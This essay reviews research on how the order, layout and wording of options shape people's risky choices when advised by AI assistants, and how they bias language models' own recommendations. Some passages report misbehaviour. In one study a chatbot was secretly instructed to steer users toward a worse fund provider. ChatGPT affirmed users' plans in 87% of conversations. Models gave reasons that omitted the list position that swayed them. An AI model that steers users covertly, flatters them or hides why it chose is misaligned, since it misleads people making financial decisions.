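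If there is an effect, it could reach many people. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys suggesting that over half of adults in the US and the UK have used a language model, the technology behind chat assistants, for personal financial guidance. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 British retail investors, in which 54% had used AI to get information about investments and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

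Banks also run their own assistants. Bank of America says its assistant, Erica, had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025. Erica gives predefined responses, so one layout decision by the bank could affect all of those users.

### Prose, tables and speech

The main reason to expect an effect is that an assistant, like the button displays, determines which numbers appear together. Someone who reads that the higher prizes are 9.60 and 19.22 euros gets the same comparison as a participant who clicked on the higher prize. The assistant also determines what users see first, whereas Mittone and Papi's participants chose what to open first. People who skim may stop before the end of an answer, much as some participants left prizes unopened.

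Assistants' answers can also be long. In an experiment on charitable giving, described below, ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation about a single decision. That much text fills several screens on a phone, so readers have to scroll or rely on memory to compare a number near the top with one near the bottom.

On the other hand, someone reading an assistant's written answer can reread it, ask for a table or ask which option is safer. They also have no time limit, whereas Mittone and Papi deducted 1.5 points from participants who ran out of time on the problem drawn for payment.

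Other differences could make an assistant's users more susceptible than the participants were. Mittone and Papi let people start only after answering every question about the instructions correctly, and their software drew a pie chart of the probabilities next to each lottery. A user reading an assistant's description of two pension funds has taken no such test and usually sees no chart.

Assistants often add a calculation, which would make some of the proposed explanations apply less than others. Liu and colleagues think that layout matters because it makes prizes and probabilities easier or harder to combine. If they are right, an assistant that states each option's expected value has already combined them for the user, so layout should matter much less. But if people are drawn to the largest prize, telling them that both options are worth 8 euros on average would not make a prize of 19.22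 euros less attractive.

Users also influence the layout through what they ask. A person who asks which fund could earn the most is likely to get the best results of all the funds side by side, and may already have been inclined to take risks. Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 US adults write their own requests for financial advice. Men's requests led to higher recommended shares of stocks than women's, and Choukhmane and colleagues attribute two-thirds of this difference to what people wrote. Records of real conversations therefore can't show the effect of layout unless someone assigns the layout at random.

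| Kind of answer | Closest laboratory condition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Everything shown at once | Few: rows and columns may still suggest a reading order |
| Prose, one option at a time | Between everything shown and the alternative-based display | The numbers stay visible, but sentences have a fixed order |
| Prose, one characteristic at a time | Between everything shown and the characteristic-based display | The same |
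| Speech, one option at a time | Alternative-based display | The listener can't choose what to hear first, and has to ask to hear it again |
| Speech, one characteristic at a time | Characteristic-based display | The same |

Table layout probably has only a small effect. Swapping rows and columns did not significantly change product choices in an experiment by Hasan and colleagues or risk-taking in one by Zhang and colleagues, though Teal and colleagues found a large effect with one pair of gambles.

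Prose could have a somewhat larger effect, because people normally read sentences in order. If the assistant doesn't recommend an option, a reasonable guess is that the effect lies between zero and the gap of 0.09 to 0.18 on the riskiness index that Mittone and Papi measured with buttons.

### Why speech may come closest to the buttons

Someone who hears the running example one option at a time has to remember four numbers while listening to four more.

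In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) tested how ordering through an assistant affects ordinary purchases. In one experiment, 218 students imagined ordering an iPad and chose between 14-day shipping for $2.75 and 2-day shipping for $11.75. One group talked to a voice assistant, another typed to a chatbot that used the same script, and a third used a web page.

| How people ordered | Share choosing the faster, dearer shipping |
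|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 51.9% |
| Text chatbot | 23.8% |
| Web page | 23.2% |

People made almost the same choices with the text chatbot as with the web page, so conversation alone seems to have made no difference. Hearing the options instead of reading them did affect their choices.

In another of their experiments, people chose between a standard and a luxury box of chocolates and then answered questions about what they had heard or read. Listeners recognised fewer prices than readers (an average of 1.35 correct answers, against 2.47) but recognised the flavours equally well. Park and colleagues conclude that listening interferes more with judging costs, which requires arithmetic, than with judging benefits, which people can appreciate directly.

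*When a Voice Guides Our Choice* (Munz, 2025) describes experiments by Munz and Vicki Morwitz that seem to show the opposite. The researchers offered people a larger, more nutritious and better-reviewed replacement for a snack bar that was out of stock. People who heard the offer accepted it less often than people who read it.

Both results make sense if listeners mainly miss information that they have to compare. The chocolates' advantages were flavours such as hazelnut with gold flakes, which sound good without any comparison, while their drawback was their price. The snack bar's advantages were all comparisons with the previous product. Listeners would therefore have given too little attention to the chocolates' price and the snack bar's advantages.

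This makes it hard to predict whether speech leads to more risk-taking. A lottery consists almost entirely of numbers, so listeners may lose track of the prizes as well as the probabilities. Real financial products also come with descriptions. If an assistant calls a fund "fast-growing" and gives its chance of a loss as a percentage, listeners may remember the attractive phrase and forget the number, which would favour risk-taking. If it calls the other fund "secure" and gives its return as a percentage, the wording would favour caution instead.

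Layout could matter more in speech than in writing, because it determines how far apart the numbers are. Munz reports that listeners did better when the offer stated the comparison directly, such as that a product had 10 more grams of protein than the previous one. A characteristic-based answer gives listeners some of this help by naming the two higher prizes within a few words of each other.

But a recommendation may matter even more to listeners. *Not-so Easy Listening* reports fifteen experiments in which people found it harder to tell options apart when they heard them than when they read them. Listeners chose the recommended item more often than readers did, and also put off choosing more often.

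Park and colleagues used voice devices that followed fairly rigid scripts, and the effect was weaker when people talked to a human. They think this is because human conversation is easier to follow. If so, newer voice assistants that talk more naturally might have a smaller effect, although users still couldn't reread the numbers.

### Other effects of presentation in written conversations

The way options are presented still affects people when they use a chatbot. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) studied 1,648 people who responded to well-known choice problems from behavioural economics through a chatbot. Before presenting a choice, the chatbot asked unrelated questions that were either simple yes-or-no questions or more demanding. One demanding example involved a fourth musician who gave as many concerts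 as the second and earned as much as the third.

One of these choices was a version of the disease-outbreak problem, which tests framing. Gain or loss wording had a small effect after the simple questions (Cohen's h = 0.205), which could easily have been chance, and a much larger effect after the demanding questions (h = 0.730). Cohen's h is a standard measure of the difference between two percentages. If people split about evenly between the options, these effects are gaps of roughly 10 and 36 percentage points.

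Pilli and Nallur conclude that a demanding conversation makes people more susceptible to framing. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the two figures suggest. The figures differ by only about 1.7 standard errors, based on the reported p-values.

Another test concerned people's preference for keeping things as they are. Describing one option as the existing arrangement strongly affected how people split a budget but had no detectable effect on an investment decision. An effect well known from questionnaires can therefore appear in one conversation and not in another, and the same may be true of the effects of layout.

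Order also matters when AI text appears next to other text. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read an AI-written summary and user reviews of a product. The summary influenced their attitudes more when it came before the reviews than when it came after, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

This is an effect of listing order, since both groups read the same two texts. It suggests that people don't fully correct for what they read first, even when both texts stay visible. However, the summary had less influence when people read the users' reviews first, so reading another source before the assistant's answer might protect people somewhat.

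### The order of answers in a robo-adviser's questionnaire

The closest evidence from real investments comes from robo-advisers, automated services that ask clients about their finances and attitude to risk, then recommend or manage a portfolio. In *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order of the answer options affects what clients say and do.

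The research began with a survey of more than 3,000 members of an American association of individual investors, about 92% of whom had over 20 years of experience. One question asked how large a fall in a $100,000 investment they could tolerate over a year, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% as the possible answers. When 40% was at the bottom of the list, 28% of people chose it, compared with 39% when it was at the top.

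Reversing the order of the answers also raised the share of people who chose the longest investment horizon from 35% to 50%. But it made almost no difference to how people answered factual questions, such as those about education. Order seems to matter when people have no settled answer, and few people know exactly how large a loss they could bear.

Yan and colleagues then ran a trial with 7,141 clients of a robo-adviser in China. The adviser's questionnaire has 11 questions, and the answers add up to a risk score between 18 and 89. Clients with even account numbers saw the most cautious answers first, and those with odd numbers saw the least cautious first.

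| | Cautious answers first | Risk-tolerant answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 3,542 | 3,599 |
| Share in the lowest risk category | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Share in the highest risk category | 48% | 57% |

Putting the risk-tolerant answers first raised the average score by 3.35 points. That is a small change on such a long scale, but the average client scored 67 and the highest category began at 69, so a few points could move many clients into it.

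Among the 1,746 clients who bought portfolios that the robo-adviser had designed, those who saw the risk-tolerant answers first also put about 3,280 yuan more into its aggressive strategy, or about 12% of the average purchase. This estimate is only just statistically significant. The aggressive strategy had a target of 47% in shares, compared with 24% for the most cautious one.

The share of clients who invested through the robo-adviser was 2.5 percentage points lower in this group. Only about a quarter of all clients invested this way, so the drop amounts to roughly one in ten potential buyers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the service steered some people towards strategies they found too risky, and that these people then bought nothing.

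This makes the result for the aggressive strategy harder to interpret, because it covers only clients who bought something. If the people who stayed away would have put nothing into the aggressive strategy, the average among the remaining buyers would be about 11% higher even if none of them had changed their investments. Some of the 3,280 yuan may therefore reflect who bought rather than how much risk each buyer took.

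The robo-adviser's rules also contributed. A client in the second-highest category who tried to buy one of the riskiest products first had to retake the questionnaire and reach the highest category. Clients already in the highest category didn't have to do this, and their report began with their risk profile, "Aggressive", which was also the name of the strategy. The trial can't separate the effect of this label from the effect of the rule.

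None of this tests layout as Mittone and Papi studied it. The clients answered questions about themselves by choosing from a list, and reversing the list changed only the order of the answers. To change the layout, the robo-adviser would have had to describe several investments, each with its possible results and their probabilities, and group those facts either by investment or by characteristic.

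The trial shows that listing order can affect decisions about real savings. Existing clients had an average of about 316,000 yuan with the robo-adviser, so people may still respond to order when the stakes are high.

The order effect applies most directly to assistants that ask about a user's attitude to risk before giving advice. If the assistant offers a list of answers, it has to put one of them first. If it instead asks an open question, such as how much the user could bear to lose, there is no list to reorder, although the wording of the question could still matter.

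In an essay for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio argues that assistants influence people mainly through the questions they ask, the options they show, and the order of each. The essay draws on a study he did with colleagues at Stanford and Reddit but reports no experiment on users. The robo-adviser trial supports one part of his argument, that a question asked before the user sees any options can change what the user chooses.

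### When the assistant recommends an option

In all the layout experiments, people received facts and no advice. Assistants often add a recommendation, which could outweigh any effect of layout.

Greubel and colleagues measured how strongly a recommendation can influence a choice. Participants first decided how much of 100 units of income to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers of a fund that followed the same imaginary index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value.

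Since both funds grow at the same rate, only the fees matter. For someone investing x units per period, the comparison is between

$$0.91\,(x - 2) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.97\,(x - 6).$$

Provider A is better with 50 units (43.68 against 42.68), and provider B is better with 100 units (91.18 against 89.18). The two are equal at about 66.7 units. At any other amount, one provider pays more whatever the index does, so the correct choice doesn't depend on anyone's taste for risk.

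Some participants chose without advice. Others first talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one of the providers. In another version, participants knew that the chatbot came from a bank whose representative could earn a bonus from their choice. Still others talked to a person who earned a commission for promoting one provider.

| Source of advice | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
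|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with an interest in the choice | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Person without financial training | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. The chatbot therefore moved choices by up to 53 percentage points, depending on which provider it promoted. Telling people about the bank's interest made no significant difference.

This is far larger than any layout effect that Mittone and Papi found, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Many participants probably couldn't work out which provider was better, and the chatbot gave them a confident answer. When two lotteries have the same expected value, neither is the correct choice, so people don't need that kind of help.

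Advice may have less influence on choices that depend on personal values. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some decided alone. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money.

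| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| From ChatGPT | £25.80 |
| From another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant, but based on the reported figures, AI advice could still have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1, compared with no advice.

ChatGPT had plenty of opportunity to influence people. It wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers and suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, compared with 33% for the humans. Participants also found it more convincing.

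However, it mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, while the human advisers did so in 47%. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the humans' £35.90. When the researchers asked the model how it would divide the money itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. An assistant's influence therefore can't be inferred from experiments such as *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which measure how models choose by themselves.

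These two experiments differ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show what makes advice effective. Greubel and colleagues told the chatbot which option to promote, while Maier and colleagues left it free to respond to the user. Also, only one of the tasks had a correct answer. Either difference could explain why advice had a large effect in one experiment and no detectable effect in the other.

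Real financial decisions involve both fact and taste. Which of two similar funds charges less is a matter of fact, and a recommendation could easily outweigh layout there. How much risk to take is partly a matter of taste, like how much to donate. If an assistant simply agrees with whatever the user is inclined to do, its recommendation won't cancel a layout effect, and could reinforce it by approving an option the layout has already made the user lean towards. Nobody has tested the effect of layout combined with an assistant that agrees with the user.

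### Medical choices

People who ask about treatments face outcomes that are harder to think about calmly than losing a few euros. *Medical Versus Financial Risky Decision Making in Older and Younger Adults* (Frank and Pachur, 2023) compared choices about medical side effects with choices about losing money in 100 people aged 18 to 29 and 100 people aged 65 to 80. The medical and financial problems had the same structure.

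In the medical problems, people were more risk-averse (odds ratio 1.52) and made worse decisions (odds ratio 2.13). Researchers call this kind of difference between emotional and unemotional choices the affect gap. Older and younger adults did not differ in this respect.

One explanation is that people pay less attention to probabilities when an outcome frightens them. *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* questions whether people making such choices weigh outcomes by their probabilities at all. Expected value theory and prospect theory both assume that they do.

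*Too Worried to Judge* reports a study in which students rated how strongly they would recommend mammograms for breast cancer and a low-sodium diet for high blood pressure. The students considered cancer more serious and more worrying. According to a summary of the study in *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care*, worry and severity mainly determined the recommendations about cancer, while the estimated risk had more influence on those about blood pressure.

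Frightening outcomes could make layout either more or less important. Suppose one drug causes nausea in 30% of patients and another causes permanent hearing loss in 1%. A characteristic-based answer might name both side effects before giving their probabilities, and a frightened reader could reject the second drug as soon as they see "hearing loss" next to "nausea". But if the reader would ignore the 1% anyway, they might also reject the drug after an alternative-based answer, and the layout would make little difference.

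The laboratory results give little guidance on which is more likely, because Mittone and Papi never tested choices that involve only bad outcomes, as choices between side effects do. A characteristic-based layout led people choosing between gains to take more risks, but it would be a mistake to assume that it would have the same effect on patients.

Doctors and researchers have long compared ways of presenting treatments, mostly without AI. Much of this work concerns patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that explain the options for a treatment or test. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten studies that asked users whether an aid was balanced.

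Six of the aids showed the options side by side, usually in a table with a column for each option and a row for each consequence. Between 70% and 96% of users considered these aids balanced. For two aids without such a display, the shares were 48% and 57%. The aids covered different conditions and differed in other ways, so the display may not explain the difference. Users' impressions of balance also don't show whether the display changed their choices or whether they noticed any influence.

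The best way to show the probabilities is also unsettled. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* describes a study of cancer screening in which people understood plain numbers and icon arrays equally well. Icon arrays are grids of small figures that show how many people out of 100 an outcome affects. In a study of breast cancer treatment, people understood an icon array with two options better than a bar graph or a version with four options. Both the number of treatments an assistant compares at once and their layout may therefore matter.

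## Whether the assistant's own recommendations depend on order and wording

Someone who asks an assistant about two investments has to mention one of them first and describe the risk as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. An agent, an AI system that also chooses or acts for the user, reads options in the order a website lists them. If such details affect the underlying language model, they also affect the recommendation the user gets, and a balanced table in the final answer wouldn't remove that effect.

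### Choices between lotteries

For *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik gave 20 language models three pairs of options:

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and repeated each question ten times. They also gave the same choices to 360 people in the US.

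The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem before they answer, made choices that closely followed expected value (correlations of 0.86 to 1). The choices of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers call conversational models, followed it much less closely (correlations below 0.5). Neither group chose much like people, whose choices were almost unrelated to expected value (0.14). Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain the difference between the two groups. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, behaved like the conversational models, while a version of it trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models.

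Swapping the order of the two options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. People responded more like the reasoning models. The published index measures only how much the choices changed, so it doesn't show whether coming first made an option more or less likely to be chosen.

In every pair, though, one option has the higher expected value, so a model that calculates both values can choose the same option in either order. The options in the running example have equal expected values, so the calculation would not favor either one. The finding that reasoning models ignore order may therefore not extend to lotteries with equal expected values.

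Assistants usually give reasons for their recommendations, and asking models for reasons also changed their choices. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to expected value. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them less, or even moved them further away. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were stable whatever the researchers asked for.

### Gain and loss wording

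*Mind the (DH) Gap!* also reports that reasoning models are insensitive to gain and loss framing, but it uses "framing" in an unusual sense. Framing usually means describing the same outcome in different words, whereas the paper's loss versions changed the outcome itself by turning an 80% chance of receiving 5,000 into an 80% chance of losing 5,000.

The study counts choices as consistent if they reverse when gains become losses. Someone who follows expected value passes this test by taking an 80% chance of winning 5,000 over a certain 3,500, and a certain loss of 3,500 over an 80% chance of losing 5,000. But someone who follows prospect theory's 1992 formulas also passes, by making the opposite choice both times. A model can therefore score high while showing the change in risk-taking that prospect theory predicts, and the score is little evidence of whether rewording a question would change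 the model's answer.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described the same outcomes as either gains or losses. In one scenario, an outbreak threatens 600 people. In the gain version, the safe programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under the safe programme. The other scenarios involved a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. The six models made 11,519 choices, answering with a single letter and without reasoning first.

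| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap after reading up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

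These are very large effects for a change of wording. All six models chose the gamble more often when the wording described losses, as people usually do.

The last column comes from runs in which the model could first open some of seven cards with further details, such as the cost or the worst case of each option. The gap shrank for every model except GPT-4o-mini. This does not establish that more information protects against framing, because most of the cards counted against the gamble. A model that gambled under loss wording would have moved towards the safe option after reading them, even if it was as sensitive to wording as before. The cards also described the outcomes in both ways, which may by itself have narrowed the gap.

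For comparison, 198 students saw the four original scenarios and the same cards. When they had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% of the time in the loss scenarios. When they had opened more than one, the two rates did not clearly differ. But the students decided how many cards to open, and the gain and loss scenarios covered different topics and came in a fixed order. The students' 19-point gap is therefore a poor basis for judging the models' gaps.

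The gap also depended on the exact sentences used. Chandramouli and Gernand rewrote each original scenario twice without changing the numbers or the gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap varied across these versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. With cards, most of the remaining gap for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario described in deaths. This may be because that scenario closely resembles the famous disease problem, which probably appears many times in the models' training text, or because it mentions death explicitly.

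### Advice in high-stakes decisions

Users ask whether they should do something more often than they ask which of two gambles to take. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 questions of the first kind, about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. The chance of a good outcome was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The question gave either this chance or the chance that the good outcome would not happen, and the model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

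The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" when the question gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. A user could therefore be told that a decision depends on their circumstances under the first wording, but that they should not go ahead under the second.

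GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often (63%) and Qwen3-VL-235B least often (22%). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed theirs 33% of the time, GPT-4.1-mini 29%, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each 23%. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models, as insensitive to framing, but that description doesn't apply to its advice.

Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with more conversational questions, three of the models changed their answers 7% of the time when a question was repeated in the same wording and 34% of the time when the wording switched between success and failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more consistent on these questions than on the original ones, changing its answer in 14% of cases.

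The study didn't give the same decisions to people, so it can't show whether the models are more sensitive to wording than people are. It did have three people rate 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. On a five-point scale, they rated the answers to loss-worded questions as presenting more risk (3.51 against 3.24) and giving firmer advice (3.55 against 3.23). So a reader could notice the effect of wording in an answer's tone, even where the recommendation stayed the same.

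In another condition, the question stated both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. The model's answer then changed about as rarely as when the same question was repeated (6.7%). Telling the model to ignore the wording helped less, and the answer still changed in 22.8% of cases.

Loss wording has no fixed effect on how much risk an assistant recommends. It led the models Chandramouli and Gernand tested to gamble, but it led those Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested to advise against taking a risk. The difference is probably due to which option sounds worse. "400 people will die for certain" makes the safe option sound bad, while "a 40% chance of not succeeding" makes the risky action sound bad. In both cases the models avoided the option with the more negative description.

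The same tendency appears when models choose products. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave GPT-4o a choice between two equivalent products. One description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, and the other that 1 out of 10 returns it. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the positive wording 72% of the time. They then raised that product's price until GPT-4o chose it only half the time, at a premium of about 22%. In the same test, the premium was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet, 1.6% for GPT-4o mini and zero for Llama-3.3-70B.

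### Position in a list

The experiments on position mostly concern shopping and travel, where the options have no stated probabilities. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents based on 17 models shop on a realistic website. Each agent could look at two product pages in separate browser tabs and had to put one product in the cart. The products were either unchanged from the catalogue, matched on rating, or matched on both rating and price.

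The table shows the effect of viewing a product first, in percentage points. A positive number means the agent chose the first product more often than the second. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| Model | Catalogue products | Same ratings | Same ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +92.0 | +92.7 |
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | (−2.1) | (−5.1) |
| o3 | (+13.4) | (−1.2) | (−4.1) |
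| DeepSeek-R1 | (+2.2) | −25.6 | −17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (−9.2) | −38.3 | −23.5 |
| GPT-4o | (−10.0) | −26.5 | −39.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (−2.0) | −10.5 | −47.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | −53.6 | −42.7 |
| People | (+4.0) | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first product roughly 96% of the time, whatever the products were. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the second product about three times out of four when the ratings were equal. Order had no clear effect on the 30 people in the comparison group, who made 50 choices each.

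Most models were much more sensitive to position when the products were closely matched. With the catalogue products, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose by price and rating, and order made almost no difference. When price and rating were equal, it chose the second product about three times out of four. Order significantly affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models once the ratings were equal, and 12 of these favored the second product.

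This supports the suspicion that the results for lotteries with different expected values understate how much order matters when options are close in value. Order hardly affected the choices of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro when one lottery was worth more than the other, but it clearly affected them when two products had the same rating and price. Two funds with similar expected returns are more like the matched products. I would also expect order to affect choices between lotteries with equal expected values, although these experiments didn't include any.

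The direction of the effect can change with how the options are presented, even for the same model. When Buecheler and colleagues put two product descriptions into a single message, GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of trials, rising to about 65% when little else distinguished the products. In the browser experiment, the same model had favoured the second product, possibly because the agents opened the pages one after the other and so had read the second page most recently.

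Buecheler and colleagues also measured how much being listed first is worth by raising the price of the first of two otherwise identical products. Models that were highly sensitive to price stopped choosing the first product at a premium of 3.2% or less. GPT-4o mini kept choosing it up to a premium of 14%, and Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B up to premiums of more than 80%. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option in about 97% of trials, so its recommendations contained almost no information about the products.

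In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), twelve models each recommended one of five invented hotels, whose ratings, prices and positions in the list varied at random. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, four Claude models and several small open ones. On average, being first in the list was worth about $12 a night, far less than a top guest rating, but one model's preference for the first hotel was about ten times as strong as the average.

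List position affected the models' recommendations but did not appear in the reasons they gave when asked. A user who asks an assistant to justify its choice is therefore unlikely to learn that order affected it.

Many of these models have newer successors, but newer models are not always less sensitive to order. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026), four models chose which of two qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness, an update should improve. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, nearly half of the clear choices flipped when the two qualities swapped places. The models answered with reasoning switched off, and the questions, like the question of how much risk to take, had no single right answer. Position probably matters most under these conditions.

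Order and wording may affect an assistant's recommendations less when it knows the user's preferences. When Cherep and colleagues told AI shopping agents that the user was on a tight budget, the agents mostly bought the cheaper product and gave much less weight to other information. An assistant that knows how much a user can afford to lose might also rely less on the order of the options, but the experiment covered price, ratings and expert recommendations, not risk.

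### Whether a model can have a reference point

A language model has no savings, and nobody paid the models in these experiments, so it is hard to say what a gain or a loss would be for them. Prospect theory could still be a useful summary of their choices if it describes those choices better than simpler explanations do.

On the surface, the theory describes some models very well. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* fitted a version of it to each model's choices. For GPT-5.1, the best fit reproduced the model's choices almost perfectly, with an exponent of 0.87 for outcomes and a parameter of 0.81 for probabilities. The estimates for people were nearly the same, at 0.87 and 0.79.

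This similarity means very little, because three pairs of lotteries are too few to distinguish a model that distorts values and probabilities from one that multiplies them correctly. The formulas select the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs with 0.87 and 0.81, but also with 1.33 and 1.16, which would imply a quite different attitude to risk. The reported 95% interval for GPT-5.1's exponent runs from 1.28 to 1.35 and doesn't contain the estimate of 0.87. For people, another version of the theory fitted to the same choices gave an exponent of 0.04.

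The formulas fit the conversational models less well, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.87. They also have no term for the order of the options, so they can't explain these models' order effects.

Experiments that keep the numbers the same and change the story are a better test. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version, and offered a safe, a moderate and a very risky option with equal expected values. If a reference point explained the models' choices, the loss version should encourage risk in every story.

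Describing the options as losses rather than gains made the models take more risk in only some stories. In a border dispute, the models avoided the safe option 33% of the time in the gain version and 75% in the loss version. In a business merger, there was almost no difference. In a story about changing careers, the effect reversed, and the models chose the safe option 42% of the time in the gain version and 87% in the loss version. Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in purely mathematical notation and reports that the effect disappeared.

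The largest effect came from a championship game scenario, in which the share of choices for the riskiest tactic rose from 1% in the gain version to 86% in the loss version. But the team was tied in the gain version and 15 points behind, with two minutes left, in the loss version. A team in that position has good reason to gamble, so the two versions differed in the decision itself as well as the wording.

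Payne concludes that the models learned these tendencies from human language, which associates some kinds of situation with caution and others with boldness. This explanation fits the results better than a single reference point does. But people's framing effects also vary by topic, so the variation in the models' choices doesn't prove that models and people choose for different reasons.

The text a model has just read can also change how loss averse its choices are. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B coin tosses that won $6 or lost between $2 and $7. Before offering the bets, they told the models about an invented experiment in which most people either avoided such bets or accepted them. The measure below is the weight of losses relative to gains, so 1 means no loss aversion.

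| What the model read first | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| People avoided the bets | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| People accepted the bets | 1.07 | 0.94 |

(These figures are for an experiment with 10,583 participants. With 43 participants, they were almost the same.)

Abstracts of real research papers had a similar influence. GPT-4o's loss aversion was 1.09 when it read nothing, 1.79 after the abstract of a paper that found strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after one that found hardly any. However, the instructions in this part of the study told the models to answer using only the text provided, so a model that followed them would imitate the people described in the abstract.

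Yechiam and Tarabeih show that a model can behave as if it had a certain level of loss aversion because a text describes people that way. They varied the prompt and not the training data, so they didn't directly test whether models learn loss aversion from what people have written. Cherep and colleagues reach a related conclusion about shopping agents. The agents were biased without having the limits on attention and memory that are often used to explain human biases, so the causes are more likely to lie in the training data or in the rewards used during training.

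The running example could help separate these explanations. Suppose the user receives 10 euros first. The safer option can then only lose money (0.40 or 8.40 euros), while the riskier option has a 40% chance of gaining 9.22 euros and a 60% chance of losing 9.48. The final amounts are the same as before.

With a reference point of 10 euros, the 1992 value function and the stated probabilities, the safer option is worth about −3.73 and the riskier one about −6.95. The safer option's advantage is 3.2, compared with 0.4 at a reference point of zero. A model with a reference point that follows the wording should therefore choose the safer option more often. A model that avoids whichever option sounds more negative should choose it less often, because the safer option now mentions only losses. A model that adds up the final amounts should not change its choice. In the disease problem, by contrast,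 a shifting reference point and an aversion to negative descriptions both predict more gambling, so choices in that problem can't show which of the two is responsible.

### The same lotteries in another layout

None of these experiments gave a model the same lotteries in both layouts, and it isn't clear that anyone has. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* always described one option completely before the other. The hotel study's main results held for both cards and text snippets, but neither format appears to have grouped the facts by characteristic.

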